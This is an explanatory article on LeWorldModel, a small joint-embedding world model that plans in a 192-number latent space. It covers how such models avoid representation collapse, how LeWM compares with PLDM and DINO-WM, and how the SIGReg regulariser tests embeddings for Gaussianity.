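# LeWorldModel: a small world model that learns from pixels and plans in a compact latent space

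## What is LeWorldModel?

LeWorldModel (LeWM) is a small neural network that learns from recorded images and actions how a scene changes when an agent acts in it. The agent can be a dot on a screen or a simulated robot arm. Lucas Maes, Quentin Le Lidec, Damien Scieur, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero introduced the network in March 2026 in the paper *LeWorldModel*. Its purpose is planning. A user supplies one image of the current scene and another of the goal. A search program then uses the model to predict the results of many action sequences, and the agent carries out the sequence whose predicted end state is closest to the goal.

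LeWorldModel (LeWM) is a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation changes when an agent takes an action. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term into machine learning in 1990. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with agents that learned to drive virtual cars inside simulations that their own networks produced. Many later world models predict the future by generating images frame by frame. LeWM instead predicts a short list of numbers that represents the next image.

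### Foreseeing where a block goes

Suppose a T-shaped block lies flat on a table and you can only push it with a fingertip. If you push the middle of the crossbar, in line with the stem, the block slides straight ahead, but if you push near one end of the crossbar, it also turns. Anyone who has handled similar objects can predict both results without touching the block. To turn it a little to the left, they can imagine a few different pushes and pick the one that would turn it that way.

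A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. LeCun describes this basic form in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation. Choosing the action is a separate job, which a search procedure can do by running imagined actions through the model.

A more common approach is to train a policy, a network that maps a situation directly to an action. A policy trained only to push a block into one corner is little help for pushing it into another. A world model contains nothing about any goal, so an agent can use the same model to plan for any goal within reach of its predictions, though the plans are only as good as those predictions.

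### From an image to 192 numbers

LeWM receives the scene as an image of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the image contains 150,528 numbers, most of which describe background. The encoder, the first of the model's two networks, compresses the image into 192 numbers, called its embedding or latent. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, which make each image a point in the latent space. Training determines how the images are arranged in this space, and nobody assigns a number in advance to a property such as the angle of the block. A useful arrangement puts images of nearly identical situations close together, because the planner measures how far a predicted situation is from the goal by the distance between their points.

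The second network, the predictor, takes an embedding and an action and predicts the next embedding. Maes and colleagues write the two networks as zₜ = enc(oₜ) and ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ), where oₜ is the image at time t, zₜ its embedding and aₜ the action. The hat on ẑ marks an embedding that was predicted rather than computed from an image produced by the simulator.

The experiments differ from this scheme in two ways. First, the predictor treats a block of five consecutive actions as one action, so each prediction jumps five time steps ahead. Second, in two of the test tasks, the predictor uses the last three embeddings instead of one. A short series of images shows how fast things are moving, which a single image cannot.

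To look further ahead, the planner chains predictions into a rollout. The encoder embeds the current image of the block, and the predictor uses that embedding to predict the one that should follow a first push. It then uses the predicted embedding to predict the one that should follow a second push, and so on. Five predictions cover 25 time steps. No new image enters after the start, so any error in one prediction passes into the next. In its abstract, *Fast LeWorldModel*, a follow-up from June 2026, describes two weaknesses of LeWM, which are that errors accumulate over longer horizons and that the steps require computation one after another.

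### Why predict an embedding instead of a picture?

Generative world models produce the future frames themselves. Genie, which a team at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, generates a playable scene frame by frame in response to a user's actions. One advantage of generating frames is that people can watch the predictions and see where they go wrong. Another is that training always has a fixed target, the pixels of the true next frame.

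LeCun objects that most of those pixels are unpredictable. In the conversation with Manyika, he contrasts video with text. A language model can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can assign a probability to each word in a finite vocabulary. Nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames of a video. The earlier frames don't contain the information needed to determine details such as the exact ripple of a curtain. A network that must predict a single frame and is penalized for every wrong pixel does best by producing a blurry average of the possible frames.

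His remedy is to let the network discard what it cannot predict. He compares this with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and predicts well because it ignores the position and velocity of every molecule. An encoder should likewise keep as much information about the image as it can, except what cannot be predicted.

How far this argument applies is debatable. Modern video generators sample one plausible future instead of averaging over many, which avoids the blur but doesn't solve the problem of specifying the whole distribution. They still require a lot of computation for planning, because a planner has to compare thousands of imagined action sequences, and it doesn't need a finished picture at each step of each one. An encoder that is allowed to discard detail may also discard something the task needs, and nothing in the principle guarantees that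 it will keep the block's angle while dropping the curtain's ripple.

LeWM offers a little evidence on this. Maes and colleagues trained a version of the model to also reconstruct the input image from its embedding. If the embedding had been losing details that matter for control, this should have helped. On the block-pushing task, the average success rate in test episodes fell from 96% to 86%. Results varied a good deal between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign of a benefit. However, the test scenes are plain simulations with little that resembles a rippling curtain, so they can hardly show whether LeCun is right about the clutter of real video.

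### The JEPA idea

LeCun's argument leads to the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns to predict embeddings instead of pixels. LeCun (2022) proposed it in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he described as a position paper. The paper laid out a whole agent, with a configurable world model, behaviour driven by intrinsic motivation, and a hierarchy of joint-embedding architectures for planning over several time scales. LeWM implements a small part of that design. It has a single level and no intrinsic motivation, and its creators list hierarchical modelling as future work.

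Slides for Assran, Vincent and colleagues (2023), *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (JEPA), compare the two designs that JEPA builds on. In a generative architecture, an encoder and a decoder predict one input from another, and training compares the prediction with the actual input. In a joint-embedding architecture, encoders turn both inputs into embeddings, and training compares the two embeddings. A JEPA adds a predictor, which predicts the second embedding from the first.

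Comparing predictions with targets in latent space creates a problem that generative models do not have. The encoder produces both the input and the target, so the easiest way to make prediction perfect is to give nearly every image the same embedding, a failure known as collapse.

Early JEPAs, such as Meta's video model V-JEPA, learned by predicting the embeddings of missing or masked parts of their input. This teaches a network about images and motion, but an agent cannot plan with the network directly because its predictions don't depend on actions. LeWM's predictor takes an action as input and predicts the next moment, which makes the JEPA a world model in the sense of the block example.

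### Learning from recordings, without rewards

LeWM trains on recorded episodes, each a series of images with the actions the agent took between them. It never acts during training, and it receives no task labels and no reward, the score used in reinforcement learning to measure how well an agent is doing. Ordinary internet video would not be enough because it lacks recorded actions. Maes and colleagues list the cost of collecting these action labels as a limitation of the method.

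LeWorldModel is given a goal only at test time, as an image. For each test, the researchers pick a random moment in a recorded episode as the start and use the image from a fixed number of steps later, called the goal offset, as the goal. The goal is always reachable because the recorded agent reached it. This setup also makes many tests shorter than the name of the task suggests. In the block-pushing task, an average recording lasts 196 steps and the goal is 25 steps ahead, so the agent has to reproduce only about an eighth of an episode.

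The researchers train a separate model for each of four simulated tasks:

- **Two-Room** is a navigation problem in two dimensions. A red dot starts in one of two rooms and has to reach a place in the other, and the only way through the wall between them is a single door.
- **Reacher** comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. An arm with two joints moves in a plane. In the version used here the joints themselves must match the target configuration, which is stricter than bringing the tip of the arm to the right spot.
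- **Push-T** is the block example. A blue dot pushes a T-shaped block towards a target position and angle, and it has no means of gripping or pulling.
- **OGBench-Cube** is the only task in three dimensions. A robot arm has to pick up a cube and put it down at a target location. OGBench, the benchmark it comes from, also has versions with several cubes; LeWM faces one.

| Task | Recorded episodes | Average steps per episode | What produced the recordings | Goal offset (steps) | Actions allowed in a test |
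|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 10,000 | 92 | a simple rule with added noise | 100 | 150 |
| Reacher | 10,000 | 200 | a trained reinforcement-learning policy | 25 | 50 |
| Push-T | 20,000 | 196 | expert play | 25 | 50 |
| OGBench-Cube | 10,000 | 200 | the benchmark's own rule | 25 | 50 |

LeWM trains without rewards, but the policy that generated its Reacher data was trained with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns from rewards. In Push-T and Two-Room, too, the recorded agents were already doing something close to the task. The model can learn the effect of a kind of push only if the recordings include pushes of that kind, and a competent person or program had to supply them. In Two-Room, the goal is 100 steps ahead but the average episode lasts 92 steps, so only the longer recordings can be used for testing.

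### What the paper claims

The central claim concerns training. Maes and colleagues present LeWM as the first JEPA that trains stably end to end from raw pixels with only two loss terms. A loss is a number that training tries to make small, and "end to end" means that encoder and predictor learn together from scratch. The formula is short:

L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term, L_pred, measures how far the predicted embeddings are from the real ones. The second, SIGReg, prevents collapse by pushing the whole set of embeddings Z towards a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

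The claim that LeWM is "first" depends on its qualifiers, because an earlier JEPA world model, PLDM, also learned end to end from pixels. PLDM used seven loss terms and so had six loss weights to tune, while LeWM has one. Someone training LeWM still has to choose the size of the networks and the length of the embedding.

The other claims concern size and speed. LeWM has about 15 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and trains on a single graphics processor (GPU) in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier world model that predicts the features of DINOv2, a large image encoder pretrained on about 142 million images. By the project's own figures, a complete plan takes LeWM about one second and DINO-WM 47 seconds. The speed-up comes mainly from LeWM's much smaller description of each image, which gives the predictor roughly 200 times fewer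 vectors to process. It is not evidence for predicting embeddings over pixels, because DINO-WM also predicts embeddings of a sort and generates no frames.

Maes and colleagues claim that LeWM is competitive with these larger systems at control. It beats DINO-WM on Push-T and Reacher but loses to it on OGBench-Cube and, more surprisingly, on Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks. They also claim that the embeddings contain physical quantities such as the block's position, and that the model's prediction error jumps when something physically impossible happens, such as an object suddenly appearing in another place.

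### Code and checkpoints

The team released the code and trained models. According to the notes for jepa.cpp, a separate project that has converted the Push-T model to another file format, the official code and the original Push-T checkpoint (a file with a trained network's parameters) are under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any reuse. The README in *le-wm*, a copy of the official repository, explains how to load a checkpoint into a planner. The project page also provides checkpoints for the rival models, so others can rerun the comparisons without retraining every model.

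Anyone who does so should note which version of the code they used. According to *lucas-maes/le-wm*, an automated appraisal, the repository was created on 13 March 2026 and last changed on 27 April, with no numbered releases in between. The repository is also small by design, with most of the training and testing code in two companion libraries, stable-pretraining and stable-worldmodel. A change in either could alter a result even if the LeWM code stays the same.

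## Why do such models collapse, and how did earlier ones avoid it?

Three images might show the T-shaped block on the left, in the middle and on the right of the table. If the encoder turns all three into the same embedding, a list of 192 zeros, and the predictor outputs 192 zeros whatever the action, then every prediction is exactly right and the prediction loss is zero, its lowest possible value. But the embedding no longer contains any information about where the block is. A planner using this model would rate every action sequence as perfect, because each one would appear to end exactly at the goal.

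*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) points out that any constant embedding, not just all zeros, gives a loss of zero if the predictor always outputs that constant.

Training can find this solution because it uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose the embedding is a single number, the block's position in centimetres. If the block moves to 4 and the model predicts 3.8, the squared error is 0.04. If every embedding is then divided by ten and the predictor works on the smaller scale, the two values become 0.4 and 0.38, and the squared error drops to 0.0004. The loss is a hundred times lower, but the model predicts the block's position no better. As long as predictions are imperfect, shrinking the embeddings lowers the loss, and so does dropping whatever is hard to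 predict, such as the block's angle after a glancing push.

Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that training a linear encoder and a linear predictor together on this kind of loss always ends in collapse. Real networks are not linear, and their collapse is often partial. Ivashkov and colleagues trained LeWM's encoder and predictor on the prediction loss alone, then fitted probes, which are small models that estimate a physical quantity from the embedding. On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate, a linear probe on Push-T scored 0.29 for the position of the dot and 0.20 for the angle of the block. With SIGReg added, the scores were 0.95 and 0.93. In Two-Room, the embedding kept more of the information without SIGReg, and the probe scored 0.83 for the dot's position. Planning was still far worse in all four tasks without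 a remedy for collapse.

### A slowly updated copy of the encoder

V-JEPA and its counterpart for still images, I-JEPA, use two encoders with the same structure. The online encoder embeds the visible part of the input, and the target encoder supplies the embedding of the masked part, which the predictor has to match. Gradient descent then adjusts the online encoder and the predictor but treats the target as a fixed number, a rule known as a stop-gradient. Finally, the target encoder's parameters ξ move slightly towards the online encoder's parameters θ:

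ξ ← αξ + (1 − α)θ

This makes the target encoder an exponential moving average of the online encoder. In BYOL, a 2020 image-learning method that popularized the technique, α is between 0.996 and 1, so the target moves at most 0.4% of the way toward the online encoder at each step.

When a single encoder produces both sides of the comparison, training can reduce the error by moving the prediction towards the target or the target towards the prediction. The stop-gradient prevents the second, but the collapsed solution still exists. If both encoders produced the same constant for every input, the error would be zero and nothing in the procedure would move them away from it.

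Ponce and colleagues examined why the method works anyway. They proved that if training converges, it generally converges to a non-collapsed solution. They also proved that the updates do not, in general, minimize the original loss or any other smooth function. Ordinary training adjusts the model in the direction that lowers the loss, but here no single number has to fall as training succeeds. When Ponce and colleagues ran V-JEPA's code for 300,000 steps, training did not appear to converge, although the model's accuracy at classifying videos rose for a time.

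These drawbacks affect theory and convenience more than results. Many of the best image and video models use the technique, and Ponce and colleagues note that methods with an explicit penalty against collapse had not yet succeeded on their video task. The two approaches can also be combined. *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2024) adds such a penalty to I-JEPA to make complete collapse less likely.

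### A frozen encoder

An encoder that never changes cannot collapse, so *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2 as its encoder and trains only the predictor. DINOv2 divides an image into roughly 200 patches and produces a vector for each. A small network converts the action into another vector, which DINO-WM attaches to every patch vector. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts all the patch vectors of the next frame from those of the last few frames. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors, and because the actual vectors are fixed, training can lower the loss only by improving the predictions.

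Zhou and colleagues also argued for freezing the encoder on the grounds that perception is a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data, and that learning a good encoder from scratch in each new environment is inefficient and often impossible. LeWM shows that learning one from scratch is possible, at least for plain simulated scenes.

Because its encoder is frozen, DINO-WM can plan only with the information DINOv2 records. If DINOv2 discards a detail that matters for a task, training on that task cannot recover it. The predictor must also predict every feature DINOv2 supplies, whether or not the task needs it. And DINO-WM relies on an existing solution to collapse instead of providing its own, since DINOv2 was itself trained with a moving-average encoder.

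### From VICReg to PLDM

PLDM, short for Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model, is the model most similar to LeWM. Like LeWM, it learns end to end, and its loss includes penalties that rise when the encoder collapses. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for navigation tasks, including the original version of Two-Room. During training, PLDM rolls out 16 steps and compares each predicted embedding with the real one, whereas LeWM compares only the next step's embedding.

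The penalties come from VICReg, a method for learning from images that Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun published in 2022. The name stands for variance, invariance and covariance. Invariance means that two altered copies of an image, such as two different crops, should have similar embeddings. A constant embedding would satisfy that perfectly, so VICReg adds the other two terms. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, write the variance term as:

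L_var = (1/D) Σⱼ max(0, γ − √(Var(Zⱼ) + ε))

Here D is the length of the embedding, and Zⱼ is the jth number in the embedding of every example in a batch, the group of examples that the network processes together. The target γ is usually 1, and ε is a tiny constant. The penalty disappears once each number's standard deviation across the batch reaches the target. An encoder could still achieve that by repeating one useful number 192 times. The covariance term penalizes this by adding up the squared covariance Cᵢⱼ of every pair of different numbers:

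L_cov = 1/(D(D − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

A world model predicts the next embedding instead of enforcing invariance, but video allows a failure that these terms don't prevent. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) trained JEPAs on a dot moving in front of a noisy background. The JEPAs encoded the dot's position at least as well as models that reconstruct pixels when the noise changed at every step, but failed when it stayed fixed. A fixed background is trivial to predict within an episode, and because it differs between episodes, it also provides plenty of variance across a batch. An encoder can therefore score well by encoding the background and ignoring the dot. *MotionJEPA* (2026) cites later work that found the same failure with other predictors and kinds of noise.

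PLDM's extra terms address this problem. In the version that the LeWM team used as a baseline, the seven-term loss is:

L = L_pred + α L_var + β L_cov + γ L_time-sim + ζ L_time-var + ν L_time-cov + μ L_IDM

In this formula γ is a weight, not the target it denotes in VICReg. The table lists the weights Sobal and colleagues used across their datasets alongside those used in the LeWM comparison.

| Term | What it asks for | Value if the encoder collapses | Original weights | Weight in the LeWM comparison |
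|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The predicted embedding matches the real one | zero | 1 | 1 |
| Variance (α) | Each number varies across the batch | high | 2.2 to 54.5 | 18 |
| Covariance (β) | Different numbers do not rise and fall together across the batch | zero | 6.5 to 15.5 | 12 |
| Temporal similarity (γ) | Consecutive embeddings are close together | zero | 0.1 to 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Temporal variance (ζ) | Each number varies within an episode | high | 0.19 to 3.0 | 0.7 |
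| Temporal covariance (ν) | Different numbers do not rise and fall together within an episode | zero | not in the original loss | 0 |
| Inverse dynamics (μ) | A small network can work out the action from the embeddings before and after it | high | 0.5 to 5.4 | 0 |

Only the variance, temporal variance and inverse dynamics terms discourage complete collapse; a constant embedding satisfies all the others. Some terms also conflict. Temporal similarity favours embeddings that barely change from one step to the next, while temporal variance favours embeddings that change over the episode, so the result depends on their relative weights.

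Unlike the other methods, inverse dynamics ties the embedding to the agent's actions. If every image has the same embedding, the small network can do no better than predict the average action. Encoding a fixed background doesn't help either, because the background looks the same whatever the agent does.

Terver and colleagues measured how much such terms matter in a model with a similar loss, on a version of Two-Room in which the wall moves between episodes. The full model reached the goal in 97% of tests. Success fell to 61% without the temporal similarity term, 47% without variance, 46% without covariance and 1% without inverse dynamics.

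### How the LeWM team tuned PLDM

For the comparison with PLDM, the *LeWorldModel* team started from the settings in PLDM's public code. They tried 256 combinations of weights on Push-T, kept the one that did best on held-out data and used it for all four tasks. The table of chosen weights gives zero for temporal covariance and inverse dynamics. A term with a weight of zero has no effect on training, so the PLDM in this comparison had five active terms and four nonzero weights.

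This complicates the claim that LeWM cuts the number of loss weights from six to one. The version of the loss that the LeWM team tuned has six available weights, but the one in the PLDM paper by Sobal and colleagues has five. The LeWM team states that the PLDM paper mentions neither temporal variance nor temporal covariance, but the PLDM paper's appendix defines temporal variance and lists a weight for it on every dataset.

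Discovering that a weight should be zero can still take effort, but it is unclear whether the search did that here. The table's caption describes the weights as the best the search found, while the column heading calls them initial values. The number 256 is also exactly the size of a full grid over four weights with four values each. That would fit a search that left two zeros from the public code untouched, although the team does not describe the grid and the match may be a coincidence.

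The team also compares how many trials it takes to tune each model. With n candidate values per weight, an exhaustive search over PLDM's six weights takes on the order of n⁶ trials, while tuning LeWM's single weight takes about log n if the search repeatedly halves the range. With four values per weight, an exhaustive search takes 4,096 trials for six weights and 256 for four. But this compares the most laborious way of tuning PLDM with an efficient way of tuning LeWM, and the team did not search all six weights exhaustively.

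One weight is still easier to tune than four or five. Terver and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they trained encoders on small photographs. At their best settings, VICReg, which has two weights, and SIGReg, which has one, achieved similar accuracy, 90.1% and 91.0%. Averaged over all the settings tried, VICReg's accuracy was 84.9% and SIGReg's was 89.2%.

How fair the comparison is to PLDM depends on the task. PLDM's loss weights were searched for on Push-T, and LeWM's success rate there was still 18% higher. The other three tasks are weaker evidence about what PLDM can do, because they used loss weights chosen for a different problem. Sobal and colleagues adjusted the weights for individual datasets, and their variance weight alone ranges from 2.2 to 54.5. The LeWM team used fixed settings for every method, which is a reasonable test of how well a single setting transfers,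 but not of the best result each method can reach.

Leaving out the inverse dynamics term is the most doubtful choice. Sobal and colleagues never set its weight to zero. The drop to 1% in Terver and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the choice is wrong for Push-T, because their moving walls create the kind of fixed background that the term counteracts, and Push-T has no obvious equivalent. Zero may well be the best weight for Push-T.

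Ivashkov and colleagues kept LeWM's encoder and predictor but replaced SIGReg with inverse dynamics as the only protection against collapse. Their model succeeded in 84% of tests on OGBench-Cube, against 59% for the SIGReg version, and roughly matched it on the other three tasks. But it encoded the angle of the Push-T block less clearly, with a linear probe score of 0.66 against 0.93. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) also trains a world model with a form of inverse dynamics as its only anti-collapse term.

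So a term that the baseline left out can prevent collapse by itself, and PLDM might have done better on OGBench-Cube with that term included. Researchers can now test this with *stable-worldmodel*, a shared platform that includes both PLDM and LeWM. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) released it partly because separate reimplementations of the same methods introduce small inconsistencies that make comparisons unfair.

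## How does LeWorldModel learn without collapsing?

LeWM replaces PLDM's penalties with a single one, SIGReg, which measures how far a batch of embeddings is from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. LeWM doesn't use a frozen encoder, a slowly updated copy of the encoder or a stop-gradient, so nothing else would reliably prevent collapse if SIGReg failed.

### From a clip to embeddings

A training batch contains 128 clips cut from the recordings. Each clip has four frames of 224 by 224 pixels, taken five time steps apart, and four blocks of five actions. For example, a Push-T clip might contain the frames from steps 0, 5, 10 and 15 and every action from step 0 to step 19.

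The model receives the five actions of a block as one input. In Two-Room an action is two numbers, so a block is ten numbers. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) describes a rebuild of LeWM from its code and paper that at first supplied only one action per block. The predictor then had to predict five steps of movement while knowing only one of the five actions, and its loss hardly fell after the first epoch (one pass through the data). Three other details of the data preparation also differed from the original at that stage.

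The encoder is a "tiny" Vision Transformer with about 5 million parameters. It cuts a frame into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each square into a vector of 192 numbers. It then adds another vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. Twelve layers exchange information among the 257 vectors, so the final class token can contain information from anywhere in the frame. LeWM keeps only the class token, whereas DINO-WM keeps the vectors of the squares.

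SIGReg pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian cloud, which extends in every direction and has points at varying distances from its centre. The layer normalisation at the end of a Vision Transformer interferes with this. It takes the 192 numbers that represent an image, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The squares of the resulting numbers always add up to 192, so every image lies at the same distance from the origin, √192 or about 13.9. The numbers also add up to zero, so the set of images is flat in one direction. Learned gains and offsets then stretch and shift this shape, but they cannot add the missing direction or let each point's distance from the centre vary freely.

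*LeWorldModel* says that layer normalisation prevents effective optimisation of SIGReg, but does not derive the reason. The geometry above is a plausible explanation. A blog post by lucaswychan, *a model trained on 200m samples still collapses*, describes a related but more extreme problem in a text model that scaled every embedding to length 1. With 768 numbers per embedding, even perfectly evenly spread embeddings have a variance of only about 1/768 in each direction, while SIGReg's target is 1. They therefore get nearly the same penalty as collapsed embeddings, and training stalled. Multiplying the embeddings by √768 fixed it. Layer normalisation initially gives embeddings a more suitable length, so LeWM would not have had exactly this problem, but in both cases normalising each example separately restricts the shapes the cloud of embeddings can take.

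LeWM addresses this with a small projection network after the encoder. The network expands the encoder's 192 numbers to 2,048, applies batch normalisation and reduces them to 192 again. Batch normalisation standardises each number across the images in the batch, whereas layer normalisation standardises across the numbers of one image. The final step is a linear layer with nothing after it, so its output, the embedding, can have any length and point in any direction.

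Batch normalisation also magnifies small differences between images, which works against collapse. It can't prevent collapse by itself, because the last linear layer can still multiply everything by a number close to zero.

### Predicting the next embedding

The batch now consists of 512 embeddings, four per clip. The predictor is a transformer with six layers, 16 attention heads and about 10 million parameters. A mask stops it from using later frames, so one pass through a Push-T clip yields three usable predictions: frame 2 from frame 1, frame 3 from frames 1 and 2, and frame 4 from the first three. The pass also produces a prediction for frame 5, which is left out of the loss because the clip has only four frames.

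During training, the predictor makes each prediction from the real embeddings of the earlier frames, a method called teacher forcing. It therefore never trains on its own output, although it must predict from that output during planning.

Actions enter through adaptive layer normalisation. In ordinary layer normalisation, the gains and offsets are the same for every input once training has finished. In the adaptive version, a small network computes them from the action a:

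x → (1 + s(a)) ⊙ norm(x) + b(a)

Here x is a vector inside the predictor, s(a) and b(a) are the scale and offset for action a, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. All six layers therefore process the same embedding differently for a push to the left than for a push to the right. The parameters that produce s and b start at zero, so the action has no effect on the prediction at first, and its influence grows during training. *LeWorldModel* starts them at zero to keep early training stable.

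A second projection network, built like the first, turns the predictor's output into the predicted embedding. The headline figure of 15 million parameters is the sum of the rounded sizes of the encoder and predictor. Singh rebuilt the released Two-Room model from its configuration and counted 18.03 million parameters, including the projection networks.

### The two-term loss

The procedure fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

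```
for each batch of 128 clips:
    z     = projection_1(encoder(frames))         # 128 x 4 x 192
    z_hat = projection_2(predictor(z, actions))   # 128 x 4 x 192

    # compare predictions for frames 2, 3, 4 with the real embeddings
    prediction_loss = mean((z_hat[frames 1-3] - z[frames 2-4])^2)

    # test the 128 embeddings at each clip position separately
    sigreg_loss = mean(SIGReg(z[frame t]) for t = 1, 2, 3, 4)

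    loss = prediction_loss + lambda * sigreg_loss
    adjust all parameters to lower the loss
```

Written out in full, the loss is:

L = 1/(B(F − 1)d) · Σ_b Σ_t ‖ẑ_b,t+1 − z_b,t+1‖² + λ · (1/F) Σ_t SIGReg(Z_t)

B is the number of clips (128), F is the number of frames in each clip (4), and d is the length of an embedding (192). Z_t is the set of 128 embeddings at position t in the clips. λ is 0.1 in the paper, but Singh found 0.09 in the released configuration.

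Dividing by d in the first denominator averages the squared errors over all the numbers in an embedding, as the pseudocode in the LeWM paper does. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026), an extension of LeWM, writes the prediction loss without the d, which adds the squared errors up instead. With 192 numbers, the sum is 192 times the average, so the two versions need different values of λ.

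Gradients flow into both sides of the prediction error, so training moves the real embedding and the prediction towards each other with equal strength. The encoder also receives gradients through the prediction, which is computed from embeddings that the encoder produced. The embedding of frame 2, for example, is the target of the first prediction and an input to the next two.

This is how the encoder learns which image features are useful for prediction. Singh confirmed from the source code that LeWM uses no stop-gradient.

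### How SIGReg tests a batch

SIGReg stands for Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) used it on still images, training a network to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture. LeWM keeps the regulariser but predicts the next frame instead of matching crops. In both cases, SIGReg pushes the embeddings toward a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. In that distribution, each number in the embedding has mean 0 and variance 1, the numbers are independent, and the spread is the same in every direction ("isotropic"). Balestriero and LeCun derive this target from an argument about unknown future tasks, but other researchers dispute that argument.

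Most classical tests of normality handle only one variable, so it is hard to test directly whether 128 points in 192 dimensions come from a Gaussian. SIGReg therefore reduces the problem to many one-dimensional tests.

LeWM projects the 128 embeddings onto 1,024 random directions. Each direction u is a vector of 192 numbers with length 1. To project an embedding, LeWM multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in u and adds up the products. The sum is the embedding's position along u, so each direction turns the 128 embeddings into 128 points on a line.

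The Cramér–Wold theorem, published in 1936, justifies this step. It states that two distributions in d dimensions are identical if and only if their projections onto every direction are identical. So if the projection of the embeddings onto every direction follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve), the embeddings follow the 192-dimensional standard Gaussian.

Testing the 192 numbers one at a time would not be enough. Balestriero and LeCun give the example of points arranged in an X. The first number follows a standard normal distribution, and the second is equal to the first or to its negative, with even odds. Each number is normally distributed and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties don't detect the X. But when the points are projected onto either diagonal, half of them land on exactly zero, so the projection isn't normal. In one experiment,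 they placed such an X in two of 1,024 dimensions, with only 100 points. Gradient descent on SIGReg reshaped it into a round cloud, using ten random directions per step.

For each direction, SIGReg computes the Epps–Pulley statistic, which measures how far a set of numbers is from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The statistic uses the characteristic function, which describes a distribution through rotations. For a chosen value t, each data point x has an arrow of length 1 that starts out pointing right and is rotated by t·x radians. The function's value at t is the average position of the arrow tips. If all the points are at zero, no arrow turns and the average stays 1 unit to the right of the center. If the points are spread out, the arrows point in different directions and partly cancel. Small values of t capture the broad spread of the data, and larger values capture finer structure.

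In symbols, for N points x₁ to x_N:

φ̂(t) = (1/N) Σⱼ e^(i·t·xⱼ) = mean of cos(t·xⱼ) + i · mean of sin(t·xⱼ)

For a standard normal distribution, the average is e^(−t²/2), which equals 0.607 at t = 1 and 0.135 at t = 2. The statistic adds up the squared gap between the two curves:

T = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

The weight w(t) = e^(−t²/2) reduces the influence of large t. In practice, a program evaluates the gap at a few values of t and adds up the results. The library that LeWM builds on uses 17 values from 0 to 3, according to galilai-group's *Source code for stable_pretraining.methods.lejepa*.

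The characteristic function also shows why the Cramér–Wold theorem holds. For a distribution of embeddings z in 192 dimensions, its value at a vector v is the average of e^(i·v·z) over the embeddings. Any v is a length t times a direction u, so v·z is t times the projection of z onto u. The value at v is therefore the value at t of the characteristic function of the projections onto u. This means the distributions of the projections in all directions determine the complete characteristic function, which in turn determines the distribution of the embeddings.

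A more familiar way to test for normality is to compare moments, such as the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. Balestriero and LeCun reject this because different distributions can share any finite number of moments, and because high powers of the data make gradients unstable. They also show that SIGReg with a test of only the mean and standard deviation amounts to VICReg when the number of directions is large. Comparing cumulative distributions is also familiar, but it requires sorting the data, which is awkward to differentiate and to split across processors. The sines and cosines in SIGReg's test stay between −1 and 1 and have bounded slopes, so a single outlying embedding cannot produce a huge gradient.

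**Averaging.** SIGReg is the mean of T over the 1,024 directions. The galilai-group code draws new directions at every training step. Singh counts about 780,000 Two-Room clips, so ten epochs would use about 61,000 batches and 62 million directions. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 directions, redrawn at every step, worked better than a fixed set of thousands.

### A collapsed batch and a spread-out one

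If the encoder has collapsed and every projection onto a single direction is 0, φ̂(t) is 1 for every t and the squared gap is (1 − e^(−t²/2))². If half the projections are −1 and half are +1, the sines cancel and φ̂(t) is cos t, so the squared gap is (cos t − e^(−t²/2))². The table compares both with the average result for 128 random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Projections of the 128 embeddings | Squared gap at t = 1 | Squared gap at t = 2 | Squared gap at t = 3 | Full statistic T |
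|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.155 | 0.748 | 0.978 | 52 |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0.004 | 0.304 | 1.002 | 14 |
| Random draws from a standard normal | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 1.1 |

At t = 1, the collapsed batch stands out, but the split batch is indistinguishable from normal data because its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. At t = 2, the split batch also differs from the target because its points sit in two clumps. At t = 3, the split batch is slightly further from the target than the collapsed one, but the weight there is only 0.011, so this hardly affects the total. The collapsed batch's total penalty is almost four times that of the split batch.

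Even data drawn from a normal distribution gets a penalty above zero, because a sample of 128 points never matches the distribution exactly. For such data, the statistic averages about 1.1 at any sample size.

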